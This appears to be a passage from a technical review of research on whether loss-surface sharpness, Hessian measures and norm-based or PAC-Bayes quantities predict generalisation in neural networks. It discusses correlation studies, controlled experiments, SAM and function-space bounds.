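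$$\text{robust error}=\sup_{e}\;\Pr_{e}\big(\text{the measure orders a pair of networks wrongly}\big).$$

A coin has a robust error of 50%. The measure in the example has 100%.

"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" (2020) tested 24 measures on thousands of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number images. The networks varied in width, depth, learning rate and training-set size. The test covered more than 1.6 million pairs of networks and checked how often each measure correctly predicted which network in a pair generalised better. Every measure was wrong every time in at least one environment, so none had a lower robust (worst-case) error than a coin flip.

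This test is severe because one bad environment outweighs any number of good ones, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat each failure as a reason to look for its cause. Most of the measures reliably predicted the effect of changing the training-set size. None reliably predicted the effects of width and depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures succeeded in a large share of those environments. Norm-based measures did best for changes in learning rate, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found that sharpness did best there, so the ranking of the two families depends on the collection of networks and the scoring method.

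### Correlations that change sign

Some of the failures concern the Hessian directly. Simple comparisons had already given conflicting signs for the relationship between sharpness and generalisation in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017), which reports the largest Hessian eigenvalue for DenseNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. Without regularisation, larger batches gave larger eigenvalues, as Keskar and colleagues would have predicted. But the regularised networks tended to have larger eigenvalues than the unregularised ones and still generalised better. Granziol later found the same pattern for L2 regularisation and traced it to the scale of the outputs.

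Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, questioned whether the largest eigenvalue should count as a measure of generalisation at all. They cited earlier work in which the correlation between the Hessian's spectral norm and generalisation disappeared when Adam replaced stochastic gradient descent. Their objection concerns networks from ordinary training, so it does not depend on artificially rescaled weights.

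Most of this evidence came from convolutional networks on small images. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, extended it to transformers, using sharpness measures that rescaling cannot change. Their main measure is worst-case and finite-scale:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\max_{|v_j|\le\rho|w_j|}L_S(w+v)-L_S(w)\Big],$$

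where $S$ is a random batch of 256 training examples. For $\rho=0.002$, no weight may change by more than 0.2% of its own size. They compared only networks with the same architecture, on the same training points, because a different architecture has a different loss surface. They also repeated the measurements after normalising the outputs, to remove the effect of output scale.

Among 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, whether or not the outputs were normalised. Across all the study's experiments, which included fine-tuned versions of BERT and the image-text model CLIP, sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. A higher learning rate helps on some tasks and hurts on others, so the sign of the correlation between sharpness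 and test error also depends on the task. In several cases, sharper networks did consistently better on test images that differed systematically from the training images.

Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and generalisation are highly correlated, from a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well. The weak hypothesis allows some sharp networks to generalise well too. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling argument is compatible with the weak hypothesis, but a negative correlation counts against both. Andriushchenko and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which they knew the right measure of generalisation. The appropriate definition of sharpness in that model depended strongly on the data, and different definitions could show entirely different trends.

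### Sharpness and complexity as two separate numbers

The studies above reduce each network to a single number. A formula that combines sharpness and complexity, as PAC-Bayes bounds do, may lose information if its constants are wrong. Cheng and colleagues (June 2026) avoid such a formula. They assume only that if one network has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another, it should have a smaller generalisation gap. Their Pareto contradiction rate is the share of these pairs in which that network has the larger gap. They exclude pairs in which one network is flatter and the other is less complex.

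Consider four networks.

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |

Network A has lower sharpness and complexity than B, C and D, and B and C are both lower than D on both measures, which gives five pairs to test. B and C cannot be compared, because B is flatter and C is less complex. In all five pairs, the network that is lower on both measures has the smaller generalisation gap, so the contradiction rate is 0%. If A's gap were 0.3 and C's 0.1, the pairs A–B and A–C would contradict the expected order, and the rate would be 40%. If the gaps were unrelated to either measure, the rate would be about 50%.

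Cheng and colleagues tested sixteen combinations of a sharpness measure and a complexity measure. The sharpness measures were the trace and largest eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian, which accounts for the size of each weight, and a finite-scale version of each. The complexity measures were the weight norm, the path norm, the product of spectral norms and the function norm (the overall size of the network's centred scores). At the finite scale used in their main results, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of half the weight's magnitude. This noise is so large that the "finite-scale trace" has little to do with second derivatives at the solution. Because the training loss is below 0.01 before noise is added, the finite-scale trace is roughly four times the loss of the noisy network.

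For each architecture, the study varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept 24 to 58 networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. The table shows some of the contradiction rates for the trace. AdamW is Adam with a different form of weight decay.

| Networks | Weight norm, infinitesimal trace | Weight norm, finite-scale trace | Function norm, infinitesimal trace | Function norm, finite-scale trace |
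|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation, SGD | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation, SGD | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| ResNet18, AdamW | 28.9% | 10.1% | 44.1% | 3.6% |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation, SGD | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
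| Four architectures pooled, SGD | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

The perturbation scale usually matters much more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue. For VGG13 without batch normalisation, the infinitesimal trace and eigenvalue, each combined with the weight norm, give 61.0% and 59.0%, while their finite-scale versions give 3.0% and 5.6%. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, a linear fit explains 21% of the variation in gaps with the infinitesimal trace and 68% with the finite-scale trace. These results count against the Hessian as a summary of sharpness, but not against PAC-Bayes bounds, which use noise of a definite size.

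The choice of complexity measure matters most when a collection mixes architectures. The pooled collection contains 152 ResNet18 and VGG13 networks, with and without batch normalisation. With the infinitesimal trace, the function norm gives a rate of 4.1%, but the weight norm gives 65.6%, which is worse than chance. Even with the finite-scale trace, the weight norm, path norm and spectral product have rates of 28% to 37%. The weight norm works well for some single architectures, perhaps because SGD with weight decay keeps the layers balanced.

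No combination works well for WideResNet without batch normalisation, where the lowest of the sixteen rates is 27.7%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would help or a third factor is missing. The finite-scale trace with the function norm stays below 13% in eleven of the twelve single-architecture collections, so the good results elsewhere do not come only from choosing the best of sixteen combinations.

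The contrast with Jiang and colleagues' scores of 0.360 and 0.398 is smaller than it looks. They also varied depth, width and dropout. A score of 0.398 corresponds to disagreement in about 30% of pairs, but those include the pairs that the Pareto test leaves out, where sharpness and complexity rank the two networks in opposite orders. A bound's formula is needed for these pairs, so low contradiction rates on the Pareto test support using sharpness and complexity in a PAC-Bayes bound but don't test how the bound combines them.

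Using two measures together adds information. On ResNet18 without batch normalisation, the finite-scale trace alone orders 19.1% of all pairs wrongly, and the function norm alone 16.2%. Together they have a contradiction rate of 1.5%. Leaving out some pairs cannot alone explain this drop, because adding a second measure made of random numbers would leave the rate unchanged on average. The infinitesimal trace alone orders 63.4% of pairs wrongly, and 84.8% for the vision transformer, so lower curvature at the solution usually went with a larger gap in these collections.

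Output scale may account for part of both results. Cheng and colleagues measure the gap as a difference in loss, not in error rate. If a network misclassifies 5% of the test images, each with a margin of about $-5$, these mistakes add about 0.25 to the test cross-entropy. Doubling all the scores adds another 0.25 without changing any predicted class. It also doubles the function norm and makes the training loss flatter. The function norm could therefore predict the gap in loss partly because it reflects overconfidence, and the infinitesimal trace could have the wrong sign for the same reason. Repeating the analysis with error rates would show how much of the relationship remains.

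### Rényi sharpness

A different response to the weak correlations is to ignore the overall size of the Hessian and use only the shape of its spectrum. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, take the Hessian of one layer, with eigenvalues $h_i$, and divide each eigenvalue by the trace. The resulting shares $p_i=h_i/\mathrm{tr}(H)$ add up to 1, like probabilities. Rényi sharpness is minus their Rényi entropy:

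$$-H_\alpha(H)=-\frac1{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_i p_i^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha>0,\ \alpha\ne1.$$

The measure is higher when curvature is concentrated in a few directions than when it is evenly spread. If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is $-\ln k$ for every $\alpha$. For uneven spectra, increasing $\alpha$ shifts weight from the small eigenvalues to the large ones.

Rescaling a whole layer multiplies all the eigenvalues of its Hessian by the same factor, so their shares do not change. This does not hold for the Hessian of the whole network. It also generally fails when only one unit is rescaled, because that multiplies different parts of the layer's Hessian by different factors.

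Rényi sharpness often disagrees with the PAC-Bayes calculation. Ten eigenvalues of 10 give a Rényi sharpness of $-2.3$, and 100,000 eigenvalues of 0.001 give $-11.5$, so the second spectrum is much flatter by this measure. The log-determinant bound ranks the two the other way round, because for a given trace, an even spread of curvature makes the bound loosest but Rényi sharpness lowest.

Even so, the correlations are high. Zhang, Sun and Liu varied the learning rate and batch size together, as well as the weight decay and optimiser, and measured the gap in loss. They also tested 72 fine-tuned CLIP networks and the 56 ImageNet transformers on which Andriushchenko and colleagues had found no positive correlation. The table gives Kendall correlations with the gap, using the Hessian of the whole network except for CLIP, where Rényi sharpness is computed from the last layer. Adaptive sharpness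 is the worst-case measure with perturbations scaled in proportion to the weights.

| Networks and data | Rényi sharpness | Hessian trace | Weight norm | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | −0.65 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | −0.54 | −0.51 | −0.11 |
| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | 0.83 | −0.76 | −0.34 | 0.26 |
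| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.82 | Not reported | −0.27 | −0.55 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, ImageNet | 0.67 | Not reported | −0.16 | −0.23 |

For single layers of the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the correlations range from 0.59 to 0.78. For the log-determinant of the Hessian, PAC-Bayes bounds suggest a positive correlation, but Zhang, Sun and Liu found negative ones, from $-0.20$ to $-0.61$, in all six collections where they computed it. However, near-zero and negative eigenvalues make the log-determinant unreliable.

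These numbers are somewhat inflated, because Zhang, Sun and Liu tried many values of $\alpha$ and plotted the one with the highest correlation. They chose the radius for adaptive sharpness in the same way, but from only 13 values. Selection does not seem to explain the whole result, since $\alpha=0.5$ or $\alpha=1.5$, depending on the shape of a layer's spectrum, worked consistently well across their tasks. They estimated the entropy from 15 Lanczos steps per random starting vector, which may give little information about the many small eigenvalues that matter when $\alpha$ is below 1. They also replaced negative eigenvalues with their absolute values.

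The ImageNet result contradicts Andriushchenko and colleagues less directly than it might appear to, because they ranked the transformers by test error, while Zhang, Sun and Liu ranked them by the gap between test and training loss. These two measures can differ a great deal when regularisation varies across the networks, since a heavily regularised network may have a small gap only because it fits the training data less closely.

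Output scale could matter here too. For two training examples in a two-class problem, with margins of 2 and 4, the factor $p(1-p)$, which sets each example's contribution to the curvature, is 6 times as large for the first as for the second. Doubling the scores raises this ratio to 53. Larger outputs can therefore concentrate the curvature on a few difficult examples, which would raise Rényi sharpness. Dividing by the trace does not remove this concentration. Larger outputs also increase the test loss on misclassified examples.

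Zhang, Sun and Liu also state two generalisation bounds, but the bounds do little to explain the correlations. In one of them, the complexity term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{-\tfrac12H_\alpha(H)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)+C}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The entropy of a layer cannot exceed the logarithm of its number of weights. For a layer with 2.4 million weights, the entropy term can therefore change the numerator by at most 7.3, which changes the bound by less than 0.01 when $n=50{,}000$. The gaps in the ResNet18 experiment on CIFAR-10 range from about 0.2 to 0.4. Almost all of the bound's value comes from other terms, including the constant $C$. The other bound divides the entropy by the number of weights, so the entropy has even less effect there.

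### Causes and valid bounds

A high correlation between sharpness and the generalisation gap can arise in two ways. Changing the learning rate may lower sharpness, which then reduces the gap, or it may affect the two separately, in which case lowering sharpness by other means would not reduce the gap. Jiang and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by calculating how much a measure reduces uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap, once up to two of the settings are known. In the least favourable case, magnitude-aware sharpness removed 5.4% of the uncertainty, the spectral bound 3.6% and the path norm 2.4%. The spectral bound scores well because the test ignores whether the correlation is positive or negative. The test cannot rule out a common cause, because that would require fixing all seven settings, which would leave nothing to compare.

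A generalisation bound can be valid even if the quantity it depends on does not cause the error. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the shortest weight vector $w$ satisfying $y\,w^\top x\ge1$ on every training example. One bound on its error grows with $\lVert w\rVert$. Doubling $w$ after training doubles the norm but changes no prediction, so the norm does not cause the error. The data and the training rule determine the norm, and a short vector indicates that the classes are well separated. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that requiring measures to be causal could exclude some that predict generalisation well under ordinary training.

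How well a measure ranks networks also does not determine whether it is a valid bound. The spectral bound is a theorem, although it ranks Jiang and colleagues' networks almost backwards when depth changes. Half the true gap would rank every collection of networks perfectly, with $\tau=1$, but it is never an upper bound on a positive gap.

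## Experiments that change one training setting or the curvature itself

Correlation studies cannot rule out a common cause behind low sharpness and a small generalisation gap. More controlled experiments narrow down the explanations. In some, researchers change one training setting and check whether a measure such as sharpness moves in the same direction as test error. In others, they raise or lower the curvature during training and measure how the generalisation gap changes.

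### Changing the amount of training data

More training data usually lowers test error, so a useful measure should fall too. In another 2019 paper, *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter found that norm-based bounds rose as the training set grew, even though test error fell. These bounds have $\sqrt n$ in the denominator, so the norms, relative to the margins, must have grown faster than $\sqrt n$.

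Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, ran a similar test for flatness. They measured the volume of the region around a trained network where the training loss stays below a threshold, usually 0.1. They moved away from the trained weights along 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the network's filters, and recorded the distance $r$ at which the loss crossed the threshold. For $P$ weights, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^P$. The largest $r$ dominates this average, so one unusually flat direction can make a small region look large.

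They then compared two networks on the same small training set. One was trained on only 60 MNIST images, and the other on all 60,000. Both fitted the 60 images, and the first had a much larger volume when measured on them, but its test accuracy was about 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the second. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. Since the network trained on 60 images could fit them especially closely, some of its extra volume below the loss threshold may reflect a lower starting loss, although which network had the larger volume did not depend on the threshold.

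This result shows that flatness on a given training set cannot explain why more data helps. It doesn't contradict PAC-Bayes bounds, which can be valid without ranking networks correctly.

Each network's volume on its own training set also shrank as the set grew. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the largest distance fell roughly as $n^{-0.18}$, so a thousand times more data made it 3.6 times smaller. This shrinkage hurts a PAC-Bayes bound less than growing norms do. If the noise a network tolerates shrinks 3.6-fold in every direction, the KL divergence rises by at most $\ln 3.6\approx1.3$ nats per weight, while the bound divides the divergence by an $n$ a thousand times larger.

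In other comparisons by Fan and colleagues, flatter networks generalised better. When they added mislabelled images to the training data, the networks had smaller volumes and generalised worse. Smaller batches gave larger volumes and higher test accuracy, consistent with Keskar and colleagues' results. Whether flatter networks generalise better or worse therefore depends on what made them flatter.

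### Changing the optimiser or the learning rate

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures computed from trained weights are fragile, meaning that small changes in training alter them greatly while test error barely changes. One of their main examples is a path norm that multiplies the squared weights along each path, sums these products over all paths, takes the square root and divides by $\sqrt n$. Rescaling ReLU units does not change this norm, so it should be one of the more robust ones.

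One experiment used ResNet-50, trained on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near $10^5$ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same rate, it was near 0.1 and fluctuated. With Adam at 0.001, it started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test-error curves were similar in all three cases.

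The path norm could also keep changing after the network had fitted the training data. With SGD, the network reached 100% training accuracy at about epoch 27, and the path norm then declined slowly. With Adam, it reached 100% at about epoch 114, and the path norm continued to rise afterwards. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam enlarges the outputs more than SGD does.

They also looked at a PAC-Bayes measure,

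$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{4\sigma^2}+\ln\frac n\delta+10},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level used for the posterior. It is much steadier than the path norm under changes of optimiser, but for ResNet-50 it gave nearly identical curves on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error differed clearly between the three and fell fastest on MNIST. The formula suggests how this can happen. If $\lVert w\rVert/\sigma$ is similar for all three datasets, the measure falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ on each of them, however hard the task is.

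In a further test, Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 images from a version of MNIST on which guessing gives an error of about one half. They used both the original images and images whose pixels they had shuffled separately for each image, which left nothing useful to learn. The last column shows a bound on functions instead of weights.

| Optimiser and images | Test error | Path norm | PAC-Bayes measure | Function-space bound |
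|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, original | 0.022 | 2,980 | 15.4 | 0.101 |
| Adam, original | 0.016 | 0.173 | 4.5 | 0.101 |
| SGD, scrambled | 0.460 | 117 | 13.8 | 0.504 |
| Adam, scrambled | 0.437 | 0.081 | 4.2 | 0.504 |

Switching from SGD to Adam on the original images divides the path norm by 17,000. Adam's network makes about a quarter fewer errors, but the change in the norm is out of all proportion to that difference. Both weight-based measures do worse when the pixels are scrambled, falling even though test error rises from about 2% to over 40%. On a fully connected network, both moved in the right direction.

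Zhang and Louis offer an analogy from linear regression for why a norm behaves so differently under two optimisers. In linear regression, the optimiser can determine which of many interpolators training finds. As data are added, the same norm keeps changing for some interpolators and levels off for others. Zhang and Louis do not show that this explains the results for ResNet-50.

### How sharpness fared in the same tests

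Zhang and Louis compared many measures on pairs of networks whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point. The instability score of a measure $C$ is the median of $|\ln C_1-\ln C_2|$ over these pairs. They computed it separately for three architectures on FashionMNIST and on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, optimiser, stopping rule and random seed, and took the median of the six scores. The table converts the scores to ratios, so a ratio of 2 means that $C$ is twice as large for one network in a typical pair as for the other.

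| Measure | Typical ratio at similar test error |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.0 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, magnitude-aware noise | 1.1 |
| Sharpness, magnitude-aware noise | 1.3 |
| Sharpness, equal noise | 1.5 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, equal noise | 1.7 |
| Weight norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initial weights | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | $3\times10^{28}$ |

Sharpness here is $1/(\sigma\sqrt n)$, so it reflects how much finite noise a network tolerates. It varied less than the norms, especially when the noise was proportional to the weights. The PAC-Bayes measure with equal noise varied less than the weight norm inside it, as one would expect if networks with larger weights also tolerate more noise. None of these measures uses the Hessian, so the test does not show how stable the trace or the largest eigenvalue would be.

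The ratio for the spectral product is enormous mostly because it compounds across layers. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it corresponds to a factor of about three for each of roughly 50 layers.

A low score is not evidence that a measure predicts anything. The number of weights has a perfect score because it never changes within an architecture, though Zhang and Louis acknowledge that it is a poor measure of complexity. Adding a large constant to a measure also improves its score. If two networks have values of 1 and 3, their ratio is 3, but adding 100 to both values reduces it to 1.02.

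Their other test enlarges the weights without changing the function. In a network with normalisation after every hidden layer, only the direction of the weights affects the output. Zhang and Louis prove that training with a suitable, exponentially growing learning rate and adjusted weight decay gives the same function at every step as ordinary training, but the weights are $\alpha^{-t}$ times as long after $t$ steps. With $\alpha=0.9995$, the weights are about 150 times as long after 10,000 steps, so the Hessian trace with respect to them would be about 22,000 times smaller.

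On MNIST, this procedure raised the path norms and PAC-Bayes measures by many orders of magnitude, while test error barely changed. In principle, the tolerated noise could grow with the weights and cancel the effect in the PAC-Bayes measure, but the frozen output layer may have kept that noise small.

### A bound on functions instead of weights

The function-space bound in the earlier table avoids all these problems because it never looks at the trained weights. Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed it in 2020. Draw a function from a prior, such as the one that random weights produce, and let $P_S$ be the probability that it fits all $n$ training labels. A function drawn from the prior, restricted to those that fit, has an error rate $\varepsilon$ satisfying

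$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)<\frac{\ln(1/P_S)+\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)+\ln(1/\gamma)}{n-1},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over training sets and $1-\gamma$ over the draw. This is a PAC-Bayes bound in which the KL divergence is $\ln(1/P_S)$. For ResNet-50 on the original MNIST images, the value of 0.101 means that $P_S$ is about $e^{-1050}$. If all $2^n$ labellings were equally likely, the bound would be about one half, close to its value for the scrambled images.

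$P_S$ is related to flatness, but it counts all the weight settings that fit the data, not only those around one solution. In Zhang and Louis's tests, it tracked dataset difficulty and the effect of more data well, and it rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels.

The bound is identical for SGD and Adam, so it cannot explain any difference that training makes. It applies to a randomly drawn function, not the trained network. To compute $P_S$, Zhang and Louis approximate the network by a Gaussian process, which describes the limit of infinitely wide layers. This approximation omits feature learning, in which training adapts the hidden layers to the task, and it may be inaccurate for networks that rely on heavy data augmentation.

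They also examined PAC-Bayes bounds for compressed networks and found that the KL divergence hardly changed with the amount of data on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Much of the bound's value came from the training error of the compressed network, which grew with $n$ until it followed the test error. They warn that such a bound can be close to the true error even when its complexity term does little to explain that error.

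### Training methods designed to find flat minima

A more direct experiment is to change the curvature. Foret and colleagues reported that SAM reduced the test error of a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 from about 18.8% to 16.5%, and that the largest Hessian eigenvalues were smaller with SAM than with SGD. Fan and colleagues found larger volumes and modestly higher accuracy with SAM than with ordinary training.

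Penalising the Hessian trace is another option, and noise can do this without computing the Hessian. For a random vector $v$,

$$\tfrac12\big[L_S(w+v)+L_S(w-v)\big]\approx L_S(w)+\tfrac12v^\top Hv,$$

because the gradient terms cancel. Averaged over Gaussian noise, the last term is the usual $\tfrac{\sigma^2}2\mathrm{tr}(H)$. Using $v$ alone has the same average, but the gradient term then adds variation from one draw to the next.

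In their work on noise stability optimisation, Zhang, Li and Ju fine-tuned residual networks this way on six image datasets and gained up to 2.4 percentage points of test accuracy over earlier methods for reducing sharpness. The method also reduced curvature as intended, with the trace of the Hessian falling by 15.8% and its largest eigenvalue by 9.7%. But the noise affects every step of training, so these results do not prove that the lower trace caused the higher accuracy.

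### Better networks at sharper minima

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* gives the most direct evidence against the simple view that flatness causes better generalisation. The study compared networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation (random crops and flips) or SAM against an unregularised network with the same initial weights and data order, using ten random seeds per setting. The table shows the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Lower values of both sharpness measures mean a flatter solution. The last column is the average change in loss for very small perturbations, divided by SAM's radius.

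| Training | Test accuracy | Gap in accuracy, points | Relative flatness | Small-perturbation sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 28.1 | 35 | 0.000014 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 60 | 0.000034 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 75 | 0.000058 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 | 89 | 0.000087 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 2,903 | 0.19 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 4,971 | 0.13 |

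Every regularised network is sharper than the unregularised one, and most generalise better. Weight decay by itself raised sharpness here without a significant gain in accuracy. When combined with a larger learning rate and smaller batches, it raised accuracy from 85.0% to 87.3%, and relative flatness rose from 9 to 355.

The increase under augmentation probably reflects how closely the networks fit their data more than the quality of the minima. Adding the gap to the test accuracy gives a training accuracy of 99.0% with augmentation and 100% without regularisation. A misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln2$, so errors on 1% of the training images contribute at least 0.007 to the training loss. The unregularised network's total training loss was about 0.0001. Cross-entropy also has more curvature when predictions are less confident, as Granziol's experiments with L2 regularisation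 showed.

Small-perturbation sharpness also depends on which images are used to measure it. For the networks trained with augmentation, it fell from 0.19 to 0.016 when the study used the original images instead of the augmented ones, while relative flatness hardly changed. The lower value is still more than a thousand times that of the unregularised network.

This explanation is less certain for SAM alone, because that network also reached 100% training accuracy. The size of the perturbation may matter more. SAM used a radius of 0.05, while the study measured sharpness at a distance of 0.00025, 200 times smaller. A network can be steeper very close to the solution and still have a lower loss at SAM's radius. Fan and colleagues measured at a much larger scale, recording how far they could move from a solution before the loss reached 0.1, and found SAM's solutions flatter. The two studies used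 different networks, so scale may not fully explain their different results, but a scale effect fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that networks often rank differently by finite-scale sharpness than by infinitesimal sharpness.

Even at the small scale, SAM did not always give sharper solutions. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it raised the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-18 from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered both of the sharpness measures that the study could compute. On CIFAR-10, a very small SAM radius of 0.0025 reduced relative flatness from 35 to 22 and raised accuracy to 73.3%. A radius of 0.25 raised relative flatness to 4,876 and accuracy to 83.5%. At 0.5, the gap between training and test accuracy fell to 1.6 points, but only because training accuracy had dropped to about 64%. Test accuracy fell to 62.9%.

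Sharpness also depends on the task. In the study, small networks were trained to separate two concentric circles of points. All of them classified the test points perfectly, but moving the circles closer together made the solutions sharper. In another experiment, growing shares of the CIFAR-10 training labels were replaced with random ones. Relative flatness rose, as expected, from 34 with the true labels to 47 with entirely random ones. However, augmentation had raised the same measure 84-fold while improving accuracy by almost 17 points.

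The study also reports that the Fisher-Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 283 as the labels became random. This comparison is harder to interpret because the norm was measured with the original labels. A network that has learned random labels gets most of the original ones wrong, so it is far from a minimum of the loss computed with the original labels. Relative flatness avoids this problem because the last layer's curvature depends on the predicted probabilities, not on the labels.

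The study interprets sharpness as a sign of the learned function's complexity, but it does not formally define complexity or settle the causal relationship. Its results fit this interpretation, though much of the evidence also fits the simpler explanation that regularised networks are less confident on their training data.

### Rewarding sharpness to delay generalisation

If flatness is necessary for generalisation, a network that cannot become flat should fail to generalise. A 2025 paper by Han, Adilova and colleagues, *Flatness is necessary, neural collapse is not*, tested this on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it generalises. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, preventing relative flatness from improving during training kept networks in the memorisation phase.

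The intervention acted on a simpler upper bound on relative flatness rather than on relative flatness itself. Opazo criticised this bound because some shifts of the final layer change it without changing the predictions. The training objective can therefore take different values for two classifiers that make the same predictions.

Opazo tested how much this matters in 45 pairs of networks. The networks in each pair made the same predictions, but one had a shifted final layer that made the upper limit 100 times larger. After one training step with the regulariser, their predictions differed in every pair. For five CIFAR-10 ResNets trained end to end, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99. With a version of the regulariser that first subtracts the mean row, the paired networks' predictions still matched up to rounding error.

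A 100-fold shift is artificial. In ordinary CIFAR-10 training, the upper limit was 10% to 12% above its centred value at the start, and weight decay reduced the difference further. But a regulariser that rewards a larger value can itself create such a shift. Each step multiplies the mean row by a factor slightly above 1, because this raises the reward without affecting the predictions. If the mean row grew by 1% per step, it would be about 21,000 times its original length after 1,000 steps.

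In longer CIFAR-10 runs, the regulariser lowered test accuracy by an average of 10.6 points relative to the control networks. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points after Opazo removed the regulariser and made scheduled changes to the optimiser. To support the claim about flatness, a network should fit its training data and still generalise at least ten points worse than the controls. None of the five runs met both conditions. Three fitted the data but lost less than ten points of test accuracy. The other two lost at least ten points but did not fit the data, so the regulariser may simply have made learning harder.

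The results on modular addition, a standard grokking task, were also inconclusive. No run showed the required 3,000-step delay, although three networks had not generalised when training ended at step 100,000. Versions of the regulariser that ignore the mean row did not settle the question either. Opazo therefore concludes that it remains open whether relative flatness is necessary.

Fan and colleagues found an apparently opposite result in modular-arithmetic experiments. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the volume around the solution shrank steadily while test accuracy rose sharply and training loss hardly changed. Volume covers all the weights at a finite scale, while relative flatness is an infinitesimal measure for one layer, so the two findings could both be true. But together they rule out the general claim that networks become flatter when they begin to generalise.

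### Why a penalty can work without being a good measure

A regulariser only has to move a network towards a better solution than it would otherwise have reached, whereas a measure has to give comparable values for networks from different training runs. A bound also has to hold for every solution to which it applies.

For example, suppose we estimate a number $\theta$ from a single observation $y=\theta+\text{noise}$, where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. The unpenalised estimate, $y$, has expected squared error 1. Penalising large estimates, by minimising $(y-\hat\theta)^2+\hat\theta^2$, gives $\hat\theta=y/2$, with expected squared error $(\theta^2+1)/4$. When $\theta=1$, the penalty halves the error to 0.5.

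Yet $\hat\theta^2$ is a poor measure of error. For the unpenalised estimate, its average is 2 when $\theta=1$ and 101 when $\theta=10$, although the expected error is 1 in both cases. A small value doesn't guarantee a small error either, since an estimate of 0 has a penalty of 0 but a squared error of 100 when $\theta=10$. Adding the penalty when $\theta=10$ raises the expected error from 1 to 25.25.

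Sharpness penalties can work in the same way. SAM or weight noise may steer training towards solutions that suit natural images, while comparisons between finished networks mostly reflect differences in output scale, training loss or task difficulty. A penalty may also help for reasons other than reducing the curvature it targets. In Wen and colleagues' networks with layer normalisation, for example, SAM found a solution that generalised, although memorising solutions had equally small Hessian traces.

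Training can penalise the Jacobians and Hessians of a network's scores at the current weights. Lowering this penalty may improve the network, but it doesn't establish the guarantee in the theorem of Lemire Paquin and colleagues, which requires the largest values of those Jacobians and Hessians over a whole ball of weights.
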